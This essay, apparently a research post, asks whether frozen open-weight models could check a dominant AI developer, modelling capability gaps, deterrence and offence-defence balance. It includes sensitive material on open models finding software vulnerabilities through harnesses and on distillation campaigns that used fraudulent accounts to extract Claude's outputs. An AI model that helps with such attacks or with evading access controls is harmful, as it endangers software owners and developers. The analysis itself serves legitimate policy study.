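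The figure of 1.9 is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR itself warns that its index covers tasks that are easy to verify, which may exaggerate the gain, and that progress before the speed-up may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Outsiders can't resolve this uncertainty because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The feedback loop also still depends on people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the main stages of training on its own, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*.

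Other evidence points to a smaller change. The public frontier continued to rise by 14 points a year. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. Anthropic's progress has probably sped up somewhat, but nobody has shown that progress across the whole frontier has.

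But the leader may be progressing faster in private. The Indian Express reports that between July and October 2026 Anthropic had finished training three models that it had not released. If the frontier as a whole moved at twice the public rate, or 28 ECI points a year, the doubling time under Naam's rule would be just over two months. That makes the bottom row of the table a plausible bad case.

### Copies, speed and hardware

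A developer can run many copies of its model at once, and the total work they do depends on how many there are, how fast they run and how good they are. OpenAI's agents now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, up from 0.5. At list prices, the median researcher's agents cost about $2,400 a day. For the tenth of researchers who use agents most, the figure is about $23,000 per researcher.

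If output were proportional to the number of copies, their speed and their horizon, running more copies or running them faster could make up for a shorter horizon. With a four-month doubling time, people with a year-old model could match the leader by running sixteen times as much of it. After two years, they would need 128 times as much. But the leader probably has far more computing power. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a loose estimate by the forecaster Peter Wildeford that AI companies use their models with roughly 10,000 times more compute than outsiders do. Even a group with a hundredth of the leader's computing power would have only 1/1,600 of its output after a year.

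Better hardware helps the group in absolute terms. Running a language model requires reading its weights from memory, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips is growing by a factor of 4.1 a year. A group whose hardware grew at that rate could get roughly four times as much work from the same old model each year. But the leader's hardware would be growing too, so the group would catch up only by increasing its share of the total.

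More copies may also add nothing if each one is too weak for the job. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to speed up the training of a small language model. Volunteers had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to about two. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5, released eight months after GPT-5, and Opus 4.8 gained about 1 and 1.5 per cent respectively, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. This is one project and the gains were small, but it suggests that the older models would not have made progress even with a larger budget. Extra copies should help more with work that splits into many small, independent pieces, such as checking thousands of files for a familiar kind of bug.

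Many people with the files cannot run even one copy, because the machine has to hold all the weights in memory, including those it does not need for a given word. The "A95B" in Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B means the model uses about 95 billion of its 2.4 trillion weights at a time. That makes it much faster than its size suggests but does not reduce the memory it needs. Storing each weight in half a byte instead of a whole one halves the memory needed, usually with some loss of quality.

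| Model size | Memory at one byte per weight | Memory at half a byte | Smallest practical set-up at half a byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 billion (Gemma 4 31B) | 31 GB | 16 GB | One high-end consumer graphics card |
| 235 billion (Qwen3-235B-A22B) | 235 GB | 118 GB | A large workstation |
| 1 trillion | 1,000 GB | 500 GB | One server with eight 80 GB processors |
| 2.4 trillion | 2,400 GB | 1,200 GB | At least two such servers |
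| 3 trillion | 3,000 GB | 1,500 GB | Three such servers |

These are minimums, because long tasks and simultaneous users also take up memory. A university, a ministry or a medium-sized company could own the servers for a model of one to three trillion weights, but few households could. Renting makes the cost manageable, but the model then runs on machines that the provider can switch off.

People limited to a consumer graphics card have to start from a smaller model, and Epoch AI found that such models are up to a year behind the frontier. If the frontier's horizon doubles every four months, a model that is twelve months behind has 1/8 of the frontier's horizon at release and 1/64 a year later.

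### Objections to the formula

A model with 1/16 of its rival's horizon is not necessarily sixteen times weaker in a conflict. METR scores its tasks automatically, and none of them involves other agents. Few punish mistakes or require careful use of scarce resources, as Witkin stresses in *Against the METR graph*, quoting METR's own list of limitations. Any struggle with a consolidator would involve other agents, punish mistakes and require careful use of scarce resources. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, adds that the graph covers only software and that success half the time is a low bar. Because of these objections, the fractions can't be read as odds of winning, but a frozen model still falls further behind with every doubling, while a lagging one does not if T and L hold steady.

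Naam argues that benchmarks overstate how well AI does real work. At 80 per cent success, he puts the horizon on actual research tasks at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on the ECI are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. If real work shortened the horizons of old and new models by the same factor, the ratio between them would stay the same. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. If the frontier's horizon doubled every twelve months instead of every four, a frozen model that started four months behind would have 40 per cent of the frontier's horizon after one year and 20 per cent after two.

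OpenAI's results at lower success rates look less favourable to old models. In March its agents completed 23 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By October they completed 35 per cent of tasks that would take four to eight hours. At that level of success, their horizon had more than doubled in seven months. OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over, which could explain part of the gain. Still, the two sets of figures are compatible if models are improving at long tasks faster than they are becoming dependable on short ones. An old model might then lose ground quickly in work where one success in several attempts is enough, as in many cyberattacks, and slowly in routine work that has to go right nearly every time.

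Growth may also slow. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggested in May that the leap made by Anthropic's Mythos might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that the company could not sustain. METR later saw no major bottleneck for the following twelve months, but had little confidence in that judgement. If the doubling time is four months for a year after the last open release and twelve months after that, the frozen model has 1/32 of the frontier's horizon after two years, instead of 1/128 with no slowdown. A slowdown does not restore the relative strength the model has already lost. Developers still releasing open models would benefit much more, since a four-month lag would then leave their models with about 80 per cent of the frontier's horizon.

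Finally, the ratio of horizons matters little for tasks that an old model already does reliably, because extra skill adds little there.

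## Theory: when an inferior capability is still enough

After a year, a frozen model might have a sixteenth of the frontier's horizon. It could then lose nearly every contest, win one in five, or do as well as its rival, depending on how the gap in strength affects the outcome. Economists model this relationship with a contest success function, which uses what each side brings to a contest to calculate its chance of winning or its share of the prize. The result may depend on the ratio of the two sides' strengths or on the difference between them. For some tasks, a model only has to be strong enough to do the task, however strong its rival is.

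### Ratios and differences

The standard ratio formula comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. If two sides commit resources C₁ and C₂, side 1 wins with probability:

p₁ = C₁^m / (C₁^m + C₂^m)

Two equal sides have equal chances of winning. The exponent m determines how much an advantage raises a side's chance of winning. Hirshleifer (1989) calls it the mass effect parameter in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*. As m grows without limit, the larger side becomes certain to win, as it is in the Lanchester equations of military combat.

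Suppose, purely for illustration, that C is a model's time horizon. With a four-month doubling time and a four-month starting lag, the frozen model's chances against the frontier would be:

| m | After one year (1/16 of the horizon) | After two years (1/128) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 8% |
| 1 | 6% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 0.006% |

Nobody has measured m for conflicts between AI systems, though it matters as much as the model's age. For example, a two-year-old copy at m = 0.5 does better than a one-year-old copy at m = 1.

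Hirshleifer proposed an alternative in which only the difference counts:

p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(k(C₂ − C₁)))

Here k has the same role as m. He expects the ratio formula to fit an open battlefield where both sides have full information and their weapons stay fully effective. The difference formula fits better where there are refuges, where information is poor, and where the winner gets tired or distracted. The two formulas diverge most when one side does nothing. That side loses everything under the ratio formula if the other side commits anything at all, but it keeps something under the difference formula because finding and seizing everything takes the victor effort.

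In Hirshleifer's example, the first side values the prize at 400, the second values it at 100, and k is 0.04. The first side does best by committing about 66 units, and the second does best by committing none. The first side then gets 93.3 per cent of the prize and the second gets 6.7 per cent. If the second side committed 10 units, its share would rise to 9.7 per cent, but that gain is worth only about 3, less than the 10 units committed.

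People with an old model could face the same choice. Extra effort has the most effect when the sides are evenly matched, and in this example it has a quarter of that effect. The weaker side's remaining 6.7 per cent also doesn't come from its tools, since it would keep that share without them. A consolidator with the surveillance that *AGI and Lock-in* describes would have removed many of the refuges and information gaps that make the difference formula plausible.

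A contest that depends on the ratio of horizons is equivalent to one that depends on the difference in ECI points, because each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about five ECI points. Choosing the difference formula therefore does not by itself improve an old model's prospects.

Having many holders may help more. Hirshleifer gives versions of both formulas for any number of players. If 1,000 separate holders each have 1/128 of the leader's strength, the ratio formula with m = 1 gives an 89 per cent chance that one of them wins instead of the leader. With m = 2 the chance falls to 6 per cent, because strength concentrated in one player then counts for much more than the same strength spread across many. This calculation ignores the leader's ability to run many copies of its own model.

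### Repeated attempts

Chess ratings use the difference formula. In the Elo system, a player whose rating is d points lower than the opponent's has an expected score of:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

This is Hirshleifer's formula with k equal to about 0.0058. Leaving draws aside, p is the chance of winning one game. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

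| Deficit (d) | Chance per attempt | At least one success in 20 | Attempts needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 9% | 85% | 8 |
| 800 | 1% | 18% | 70 |
| 1,200 | 0.1% | 2% | 694 |

Repeated attempts can make up for a deficit of 400 points, but each further 400 points multiplies the number of attempts needed by about ten. If the odds of success equalled the ratio of the models' horizons, and the frontier horizon doubled every four months, a model that was four months behind at release would be 400 points behind nine months later and 1,200 points behind three years after release.

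The 85 per cent figure depends heavily on the attempts being independent. Suppose instead that the old model always finds a weakness in 9 per cent of targets and never finds one in the rest. Twenty attempts on the same target would then succeed no more often than one. This is a realistic worry because copies of the same model have the same blind spots. Using different tools, training the model further or choosing different targets would make the attempts less alike.

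A defender may also notice a failed attempt and shut the attacker out for good. If each failure carries a one-in-five chance of this, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding falls from 85 to 33 per cent at a 400-point deficit. At 1,200 points it is half a per cent, and unlimited attempts would not raise either figure.

One success may not be enough. If a consolidator can restore its systems from backups within a day, a single successful attack is only a nuisance, and stopping the consolidator for good would require repeated successes. An attacker at a 400-point deficit who needs at least three successes in twenty attempts has a 27 per cent chance.

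Repetition also favours the leader when it attacks. Under this formula, an organisation 400 points behind has practically no chance of repelling all of twenty attacks. An old copy is therefore most useful to a holder that needs to succeed only once, and least useful to one that must succeed every time.

### When only the task counts

For a task with no opponent, the difficulty of the task takes the place of the rival's rating. If A is the model's ability and θ the task's difficulty on the same scale:

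p = 1 / (1 + 10^((θ − A)/400))

A model 400 points above a task succeeds 91 per cent of the time, however good the leader's model becomes. The steeper the curve relating success to the point gap, the closer it comes to a strict threshold, below which the model fails and above which it succeeds.

Some contests against an opponent work this way too, because they have a performance ceiling, a level beyond which extra skill adds nothing. A program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly never loses, even to a program built fifty years later. It is less clear whether anything that matters in a struggle with a consolidator has so low a ceiling.

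An old model keeps its chance of success only while the threshold stays fixed. Suppose the leader makes the task 100 points harder each year, for example by repairing the systems that an attacker would have to break into. The old model's chance of success then falls from 91 per cent to 50 after four years and to 9 after eight. The outcome again depends on what the leader does, but on its defensive work rather than the strength of its best model. If the leader uses its advantage for other things, the threshold does not move.

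The order in which people gain a capability also matters. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of more efficient computing. The access effect lets more people obtain a model of a given performance because it costs less. The performance effect gives everyone a better model for the same money. In the paper's example, the largest investor is the first to reach some capability X. By the time a second developer with a moderate budget reaches X, both it and the largest investor could train a substantially better model.

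If open-weight releases stop, cheaper hardware still lets more of the people who can only use published weights run the last open model, so access to X keeps spreading. But they no longer get a better model for the same money unless they train one themselves. The access effect is enough if they only need X.

The same sequence gives the leader time to prepare. Because it has X first, it can use X to find out what X makes possible, then fix what it can. The lag of six to ten months supported by the release records gives the leader that long to prepare defences against each new open model. Once open releases stop, this head start keeps growing.

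### Who benefits when both sides can do more

The offence–defence balance compares the cost of attacking with the cost of defending. *Offense defense balance* (2025), a set of notes on the literature, gives one definition: the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) use simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit software flaws. They find that when both sides invest more, the increase favours the attacker at low levels of investment and the defender at high levels.

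According to an article in War on the Rocks, when attackers and defenders both begin to find more software flaws, the attacker gains at first because it finds many that the defender has not yet repaired. Eventually the defender finds every flaw that anyone could find, and the attacker has none left to use.

A small calculation reproduces the pattern. If each side finds any given flaw with probability x, independently of the other, the share of flaws that the attacker finds and the defender misses is x(1 − x). This share is 9 per cent when x is 0.1, rises to 25 per cent when x is 0.5, and falls to about 1 per cent when x is 0.99.

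With an old model, the defender may never reach that last stage. Suppose the old model has a 90 per cent chance of finding each flaw, however long it runs, while the leader's new model finds them all. In a program with 50 flaws, the leader could still exploit about five. If the program has three flaws, the old model has a 73 per cent chance of finding them all. Defending with an old model is therefore much more promising for small, simple systems that their owners can examine completely.

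The leader has an advantage when it defends itself against old open-weight models. If its new model finds every software flaw the old ones can find, and more, the leader can fix every flaw they might exploit. Growing capability on both sides therefore favours defence, but mostly the leader's. This advantage doesn't extend to systems the leader cannot repair, such as a supplier's neglected server, or to methods that don't rely on software flaws, such as deceiving an employee.

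These results also assume that both sides keep playing the same roles. The forum post *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* argues that technologies have no fixed balance between offence and defence, and that their effects depend mostly on strategy and politics. Missile defences, for instance, can be highly destabilising. This objection applies especially to model weights, since a system's owner or an intruder can use the same file to search for flaws. But the post also acknowledges that AI has some unique features, so the lessons of older weapons don't fully apply.

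### Keeping a share

A group might avoid domination without winning any contest, by keeping its share of the world's resources. Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, considers a world where some AI systems have goals that conflict with those of humans. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to gain long-run influence, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would gain it about as much. Both sides want flexible influence, which they can later use for any purpose. The name comes from game theory, where a player in certain games can adopt the opponent's winning strategy.

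By this logic, a small party keeps its share of resources as long as it earns the same return as everyone else. A group with 10 per cent of all resources would still have 10 per cent in a century. But if its resources grow by 15 per cent a year while everyone else's grow by 30 per cent because they have better AI, after ten years it will have about four times the resources it started with but only about 3 per cent of the total.

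Strategy-stealing therefore requires more than a fair starting share:

- The group's AI has to be about as productive as the leader's for the same resources.
- The group, or its AI, has to recognise a good strategy early enough to copy it.
- Its resources have to be of a kind that it can redirect, and nobody may simply confiscate them.

In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai argues that successful copying should not be the default assumption, because people make mistakes, such as failing to understand a subtle strategy well enough to imitate it. He also thinks it is clearer to treat strategy-stealing as a goal. Christiano replies that he meant it as a premise for arguments and would welcome a better name for the goal of making it true. He adds, in response to the concern about understanding, that the humans' AI would judge resources using everything the hostile systems know about which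 ones will be useful.

A stale model cannot meet that condition. It was trained before the leader's newer systems existed, so it lacks their discoveries. A group that relies on it could still copy simple strategies, such as buying land or chips, but would tend to miss those that depend on newer technology. The group might preserve its share better by owning part of the leader's business, which it could do without any AI. But its wealth would then depend on the leader continuing to honour its property rights, and a counterweight is meant to prevent that kind of dependence.

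### Why small nuclear arsenals deter

The best-developed argument that an inferior force can be enough comes from nuclear deterrence. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz (1981) distinguishes two ways to dissuade an attacker: defence, which makes an attack hard to carry out, and deterrence, which threatens punishment afterwards. A purely deterrent force cannot stop an attack, but because it relies on the threat of punishment, it doesn't have to match the attacker's army.

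The British battleship *Dreadnought* made older battleships obsolete in 1906 because it had longer range and greater firepower, and battleships fought each other. A new missile does not make older ones obsolete in this way. Waltz quotes the strategist Bernard Brodie's remark that weapons which "do not have to fight their like" stay useful when newer types appear. When Waltz was writing, the United States had about ten thousand strategic warheads to the Soviet Union's six thousand, and he thought the difference made neither side safer.

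Waltz applies the argument to China, whose force around 1980 was small and old by Soviet standards. In a 1979 study, a pseudonymous writer doubted that it could deter the Soviet Union, since the missiles were inaccurate and the Soviets had probably located nearly all of them. Waltz replied that "nearly all" was not good enough, because Soviet leaders would have had to risk several cities for a modest gain, without being sure that even Moscow would survive. In his view, a low chance of very great damage was enough to deter them. He argues for judging retaliatory forces in absolute terms, but still requires a minimum capability, which he says nobody can specify precisely.

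A threat works if the chance of retaliation multiplied by the damage exceeds what the attacker stands to gain. The damage must therefore be more than eleven times the gain if the chance is 9 per cent, and more than a thousand times if it is 0.1 per cent. Nuclear weapons can do enough damage to meet even the harder condition. A cyberattack that disrupts a company for a week can't, so the chance of carrying it out matters much more.

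Waltz sets three requirements for a deterrent force. Part of it must appear able to survive an attack and strike back. Its survival must not depend on firing early on what may be a false alarm. It must also be secure against accidental or unauthorised use. In a later version of the argument, which The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?* criticises, he concludes that comparing forces is irrelevant if no state can be confident of disarming another.

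Technology may be reducing that confidence. Lieber and Press (2017), in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, describe three ways of protecting an arsenal: hardening it, hiding it, and having more weapons than the enemy can destroy. Greater accuracy makes hardening less effective, and better sensors make weapons harder to hide. In 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo. Lieber and Press put the chance at about 90 per cent by 2017.

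Suppose an attacker aims two warheads at each of 200 silos, and each warhead succeeds or fails independently. At the 1985 figure, about 166 silos survive. At the 2017 figure, about two survive, and there is a 13 per cent chance that none do. A third warhead for each silo raises that chance to 82 per cent. Waltz would say that the remaining 18 per cent risk of retaliation is still far too high, and he may be right. But the weaker state's silos have lost most of their protection, even though the silos themselves have not changed.

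Hiding weapons has also become harder, though mobile ones are still very hard to find. The American-led coalition had enormous difficulty locating Iraq's mobile missiles in 1991. Lieber and Press expect the gap between strong and weak states to widen, as strong states keep their weapons safe and weaker ones struggle to do so. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes the missiles and the methods used to hunt them as two systems that evolve together. A force that was no longer updated would stop adapting to new ways of finding it.

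Better AI could speed up the hunt for mobile launchers. *AI and ISR*, a forum post, argues that these launchers have been safe mainly because no team of analysts could search so much sensor data in time, and that machine learning is unusually good at this kind of search. The post describes a mechanism but gives no measurements. Even if retaliation itself needs only a fixed level of ability, relative capability can still matter, because surviving long enough to retaliate depends on how well the rival can search.

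### Copies that nobody commands

Published weights easily meet part of Waltz's first requirement. He imagined a small state protecting itself with ten real weapons and ten dummies. A popular open model may be stored on many thousands of drives, and every copy is perfect. The leader cannot know that it has found them all. It could more easily seize the servers that run the largest models, which would leave many holders with files they can't use.

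Copies also meet the second requirement, as long as the holders keep their hardware. If a consolidator began seizing servers, some holders might feel they had to act at once or not at all.

The comparison with nuclear weapons fails on the third requirement. Deterrence depends as much on the promise that the other side will be safe if it shows restraint as on the threat. A government can make that promise because it decides whether to launch its missiles, but no one can make it to a consolidator on behalf of everybody who has downloaded a model.

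Let G be what the consolidator gains by seizing control and D the damage that copies could do to it. Let q₁ be the chance of suffering that damage if it goes ahead, and q₀ the chance if it holds back. The threat deters only if:

D × (q₁ − q₀) > G

Suppose the consolidator would gain 10 by going ahead, and an attack would do damage of 100. A state that controls its copies might retaliate with a probability of 30 per cent and attack without provocation with a probability of 1 per cent. Restraint then reduces the expected damage by 29, which is more than the gain, so the consolidator holds back. Now suppose the copies belong to thousands of strangers, some of whom would attack anyway, so that the probability of an unprovoked attack, q₀, is 25 per cent, while the probability of retaliation is still 30 per cent. The consolidator faces more danger overall, but it goes ahead because restraint would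 reduce the expected damage by only 5, which is less than the gain.

The effect can even reverse if taking control would let the consolidator track down dangerous copies. In that case, q₁ could be lower than q₀, and the copies would give the consolidator another reason to take control. Waltz applies the same logic to preventive war, where a strong state may be tempted to strike before a weaker one becomes dangerous. The public might also support a crackdown, because much of the damage would fall on ordinary people.

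Holders of the weights also risk being blamed for anonymous attacks. Waltz suggests that a nuclear-armed Libya would have had to be cautious even in its rhetoric, because a state struck by an unknown attacker might blame Libya and use the chance to silence it. A leader could likewise blame an attack on whichever holder it most wanted to suppress.

The main objection to Waltz is also stronger when there are many independent holders. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the spread of nuclear weapons makes disaster more likely through accidents, miscalculation and the biases of military organisations. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate unfair, because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz every time. If each of 1,000 holders had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a serious incident in a given year, the chance of at least one incident that year would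 be 63 per cent.

Deterrence applies best to a state that has its own copies of the weights, its own hardware and a chain of command, because it can make a threat, set a condition and hold back if the condition is met. But others would have the same files, so the state could not prove that an attack came from somebody else. Widely shared weights are therefore a worse basis for deterrence than weights that one government holds in secret, although they are harder to destroy.

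### Who sets the threshold, and who can move it

Exit has the firmest threshold because it depends mostly on the holder's own needs. Suppose the leader's service is worth 100 a year to a clinic, while an old copy is worth 60 and costs 10 to run. The leader cannot charge more than 50 without losing the customer. If its service later becomes worth 200, it can charge up to 150, but the clinic still gets at least the 50 it would net from the old copy. The alternative limits the leader even if the clinic never uses it. *Economics of Conflict* makes a similar point about weapons, which can serve as a bargaining tool and a deterrent without open fighting.

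The leader can still raise this threshold by selling its newest model to competitors of people who use the old one. If it has political power, it could also require approved AI for medical records or bank transfers, or cut off the supply of replacement chips. These measures take effort and are visible, whereas a clinic with no competitors and working hardware might keep using an adequate copy for many years.

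An old model is good enough for defence if it finds nearly every vulnerability that the attacker can find. A leader raises that threshold whenever it improves its own model, but the threshold stays the same against criminals using the same old model. An old model may therefore still protect a hospital from ordinary intruders even when it no longer protects against a consolidator.

Deterrence requires the ability to cause damage that the consolidator would find unacceptable. That threshold depends on the consolidator's tolerance for loss and its exposure. The consolidator can raise the threshold by repairing its systems, keeping backups and moving anything vital out of reach. Harms that depend on slow-changing facts about the physical world would be harder to guard against than harms that depend on software, which its owner can replace. But more capability would not solve the problem of command,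 so holders far above the threshold could still fail to deter anyone.

Rebuilding may have the sharpest threshold, which is the level of ability at which successive gains stop shrinking. Suppose a group uses an old model for research, improves it by 10 points, and then uses the improved model for the next round. If each round gains half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds 20 points. If each gains 90 per cent as much, the limit is 100 points. If each gains at least as much as the last, improvement continues until something else runs out, such as chips or data.

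That threshold depends on the difficulty of the research and on the group's hardware and expertise. A leader can't make the research harder, but it can restrict chips and keep its own methods secret, which has much the same effect. Nobody has shown that any model has crossed the threshold without human help. Even Anthropic's systems, which were well ahead of any open model, depended on people when METR reviewed them in October. If a published model did cross it, a group whose horizon doubled every eight months would still fall further behind a leader whose horizon doubled every four.

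## Experiments on improving a model after its release

People who have an old model's weights can improve the model without its developer's help. They can train it further, build better software around it, use more computation on each answer, combine it with other models, or train it on a stronger model's answers. The leader can do most of this too. Training on a stronger model's answers also works only while outsiders have access to that model.

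### How the methods work

Developers build a language model in two stages. Pretraining takes a great deal of computing power and gives the model its basic abilities. Post-training then refines how it does particular tasks. Anyone with the weights can do more post-training. They can collect worked examples and adjust the weights so that the model imitates them. They can also give the model tasks whose results a program can check, then adjust the weights to make successful attempts more likely.

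A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts without changing its weights. In a search for security flaws, for example, the harness gives the model code, runs the test the model writes, returns the result and prompts it for the next step.

Using more computation usually means having the model attempt a problem many times, then choosing an answer by a vote, an automatic test or a second model trained to judge answers. Combining models helps if they make different mistakes. In distillation, the holder asks a stronger model questions and uses its answers as training examples.

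### What these methods gained in 2023

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares many such methods by estimating how much more computation the original training would have needed to reach the same score without each one. Most methods matched the effect of more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some matched more than a twentyfold increase. Any further training usually cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

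| Method | Equivalent increase in training computation | One-off cost, as a share of original training | Computation per answer (original = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20× | 0.1% | 1 |
| A harness that explores and tests many solutions (LATS) | Over 10× | None | 80 |
| A trained judge choosing among 100 answers | Over 26× | 0.05% | 200 |
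| Training a small model on a larger one's explanations | About 10× | 2.5% | 1 |

With the LATS harness, GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on a programming test, although GPT-4 had taken roughly ten times as much computation to train. But GPT-4 had only a simple prompt with a few examples. Davidson and colleagues' estimates are also rough, because they worked from other people's published results and had little confidence in any single figure. Each gain applies to particular tasks, whereas more pretraining tends to help with nearly everything.

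### Gains the leader can copy

In an experiment with the programming model AlphaCode, which Davidson and colleagues also analyse, six improvements to training and the choice of answers let a smaller model outperform a larger one only when the larger one lacked them. With 1,000 candidate answers per problem, a model with about a billion weights solved 6.7 per cent of the problems without the improvements, while a model with 300 million weights solved 7.5 per cent with them. With the same improvements, the larger model solved 12.2 per cent.

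The time-horizon formula can roughly convert such gains into months of frontier progress. If the frontier's horizon doubles every four months, a harness that quadruples an old model's horizon makes up for eight months of frontier progress. If the leader's model gains just as much from the same harness, the old model gets no closer to it. But the old model can still do tasks that it could not do before, which may be enough for exit.

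Holders could also keep improving the model year after year. Suppose it starts with half the frontier's horizon, and their work doubles its horizon every twelve months while the frontier's doubles every four months. The old model then has 1/8 of the frontier's horizon after one year and 1/32 after two, compared with 1/16 and 1/128 if nobody improves it. The frontier's doubling rate includes everything the leader does to improve its own model.

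Some methods may even widen the gap. Davidson and colleagues note that asking a model to reason step by step usually helps larger models more, and that many improvements work only once a model is large enough. But a method applied to both models can narrow the gap if the stronger one already does nearly everything the test requires.

### Harnesses for finding software flaws

Iozzo, in *Harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, compared open models with Anthropic's Opus at finding vulnerabilities. He ran them in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming harness, and then examined whether the harness affected the results. The open models trailed Opus on the harder targets, but a good harness closed most of the gap. Anthropic had already announced Mythos, a stronger model than Opus, when Iozzo wrote, so his result does not show how close a harness would bring an open model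 to the frontier.

Another researcher built a vulnerability search on his own open-source framework, IronCurtain, and ran it with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and Z.ai's open GLM 5.1. In *Finding zero days with any model* (APNIC, 2026), he reports replicating discoveries credited to frontier models and finding new flaws in widely used software. He concludes that the ability to find flaws depends on the harness as well as the model. The new flaws are better evidence for this than the replications, because someone repeating a published discovery already knows there is something to find.

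The choice of harness can matter more than the choice of model. In June 2026, the security company Semgrep tested models on a common flaw that lets one user access another's data (*We have Mythos at Home*, 2026). It scored them by F1, a measure that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms. GLM 5.2 scored 39 per cent with only a prompt, and Claude Code scored 32 per cent. Semgrep's own system, with a purpose-built harness, scored between 53 and 61 per cent. Semgrep has an interest in this result, but a specialised harness plausibly helps most with a narrow and familiar kind of flaw.

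Harnesses can also make small models useful. SRLabs' *Beyond Fable* describes a test of a 35-billion-weight Qwen model that ran entirely on a Mac laptop. On a financial app and a voting app, the model reported about as many findings as GLM-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, including some that they had missed, though its findings may not have been as serious. SRLabs got its best results by pairing the local model with a frontier model in the cloud, without showing the cloud model any source code. A consolidator could cut off access to the cloud model.

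### Further training and combined models

Iozzo reports that GLM-5 and GLM-5.1 share the same base model, which makes comparing them unusually clean. noze's *GLM-5.3* reports that GLM-5 scored 43.2 per cent on CyberGym, a test of work on software vulnerabilities, and GLM-5.1 scored 68.7 per cent. Both used Claude Code as the harness. Iozzo found that GLM-5.1 matched Opus across the board and concludes that post-training matters more than a model's architecture.

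The results show that a base model can have much more ability than its first release reveals. Z.ai did the extra training itself, with its own staff and data, so the results don't show that outsiders could bring out that ability. Z.ai also submitted the CyberGym scores. Some of its training data may have come from stronger American models, in which case the gain would be partly due to distillation.

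Two open models can also do better together than either does alone. *DeepSeek v4 thinks different* reports a test in which models tried to break into ten simulated systems. DeepSeek v4 Pro and GLM 5.1 approached the systems differently, and together they matched Claude Opus 4.7. The pair had budgets of 10 and 50 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), twice what each model had alone, so some of the gain may have come from the extra attempts. The method would still work after open releases stopped, if holders had kept more than one model.

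### Distillation

Unlike the other methods, distillation passes the leader's progress on to outsiders. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had a smaller OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's open Qwen2.5-72B further, as NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* reports. Anyone who keeps such a collection can reuse it without going back to OpenAI. But the researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation would leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

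In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counts over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

- DeepSeek accounted for more than 150,000. Some asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and others had it grade answers, so that its judgements could guide another model's training.
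- Moonshot accounted for more than 3.4 million, aimed at programming, tool use and reasoning.
- MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Anthropic based these attributions on network addresses, account data and sometimes information from other companies. It also used them to argue for tighter chip export controls, which would hurt the companies it accused. The counts don't show how much any model gained.

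None of the three companies had responded when Latent Space covered the accusations. Military Times' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026) reports that in July Moonshot denied an American government allegation that it had built Kimi K3 by distillation, and credited its own innovations. Researchers at Graphistry suggested that Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not answer Axios' request for comment for *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). An American official cited by NDTV said Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitment.

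By September Anthropic had linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected distillation and named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai among those responsible.

Kimi K3's uneven abilities may be indirect evidence of distillation. The model did well on general benchmarks but much worse than leading American models at exploiting software flaws, in a joint test by British and American government institutes. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this weakness may come from training on Claude's answers, which would include few examples of such work because Anthropic blocks advanced requests about cyberattacks.

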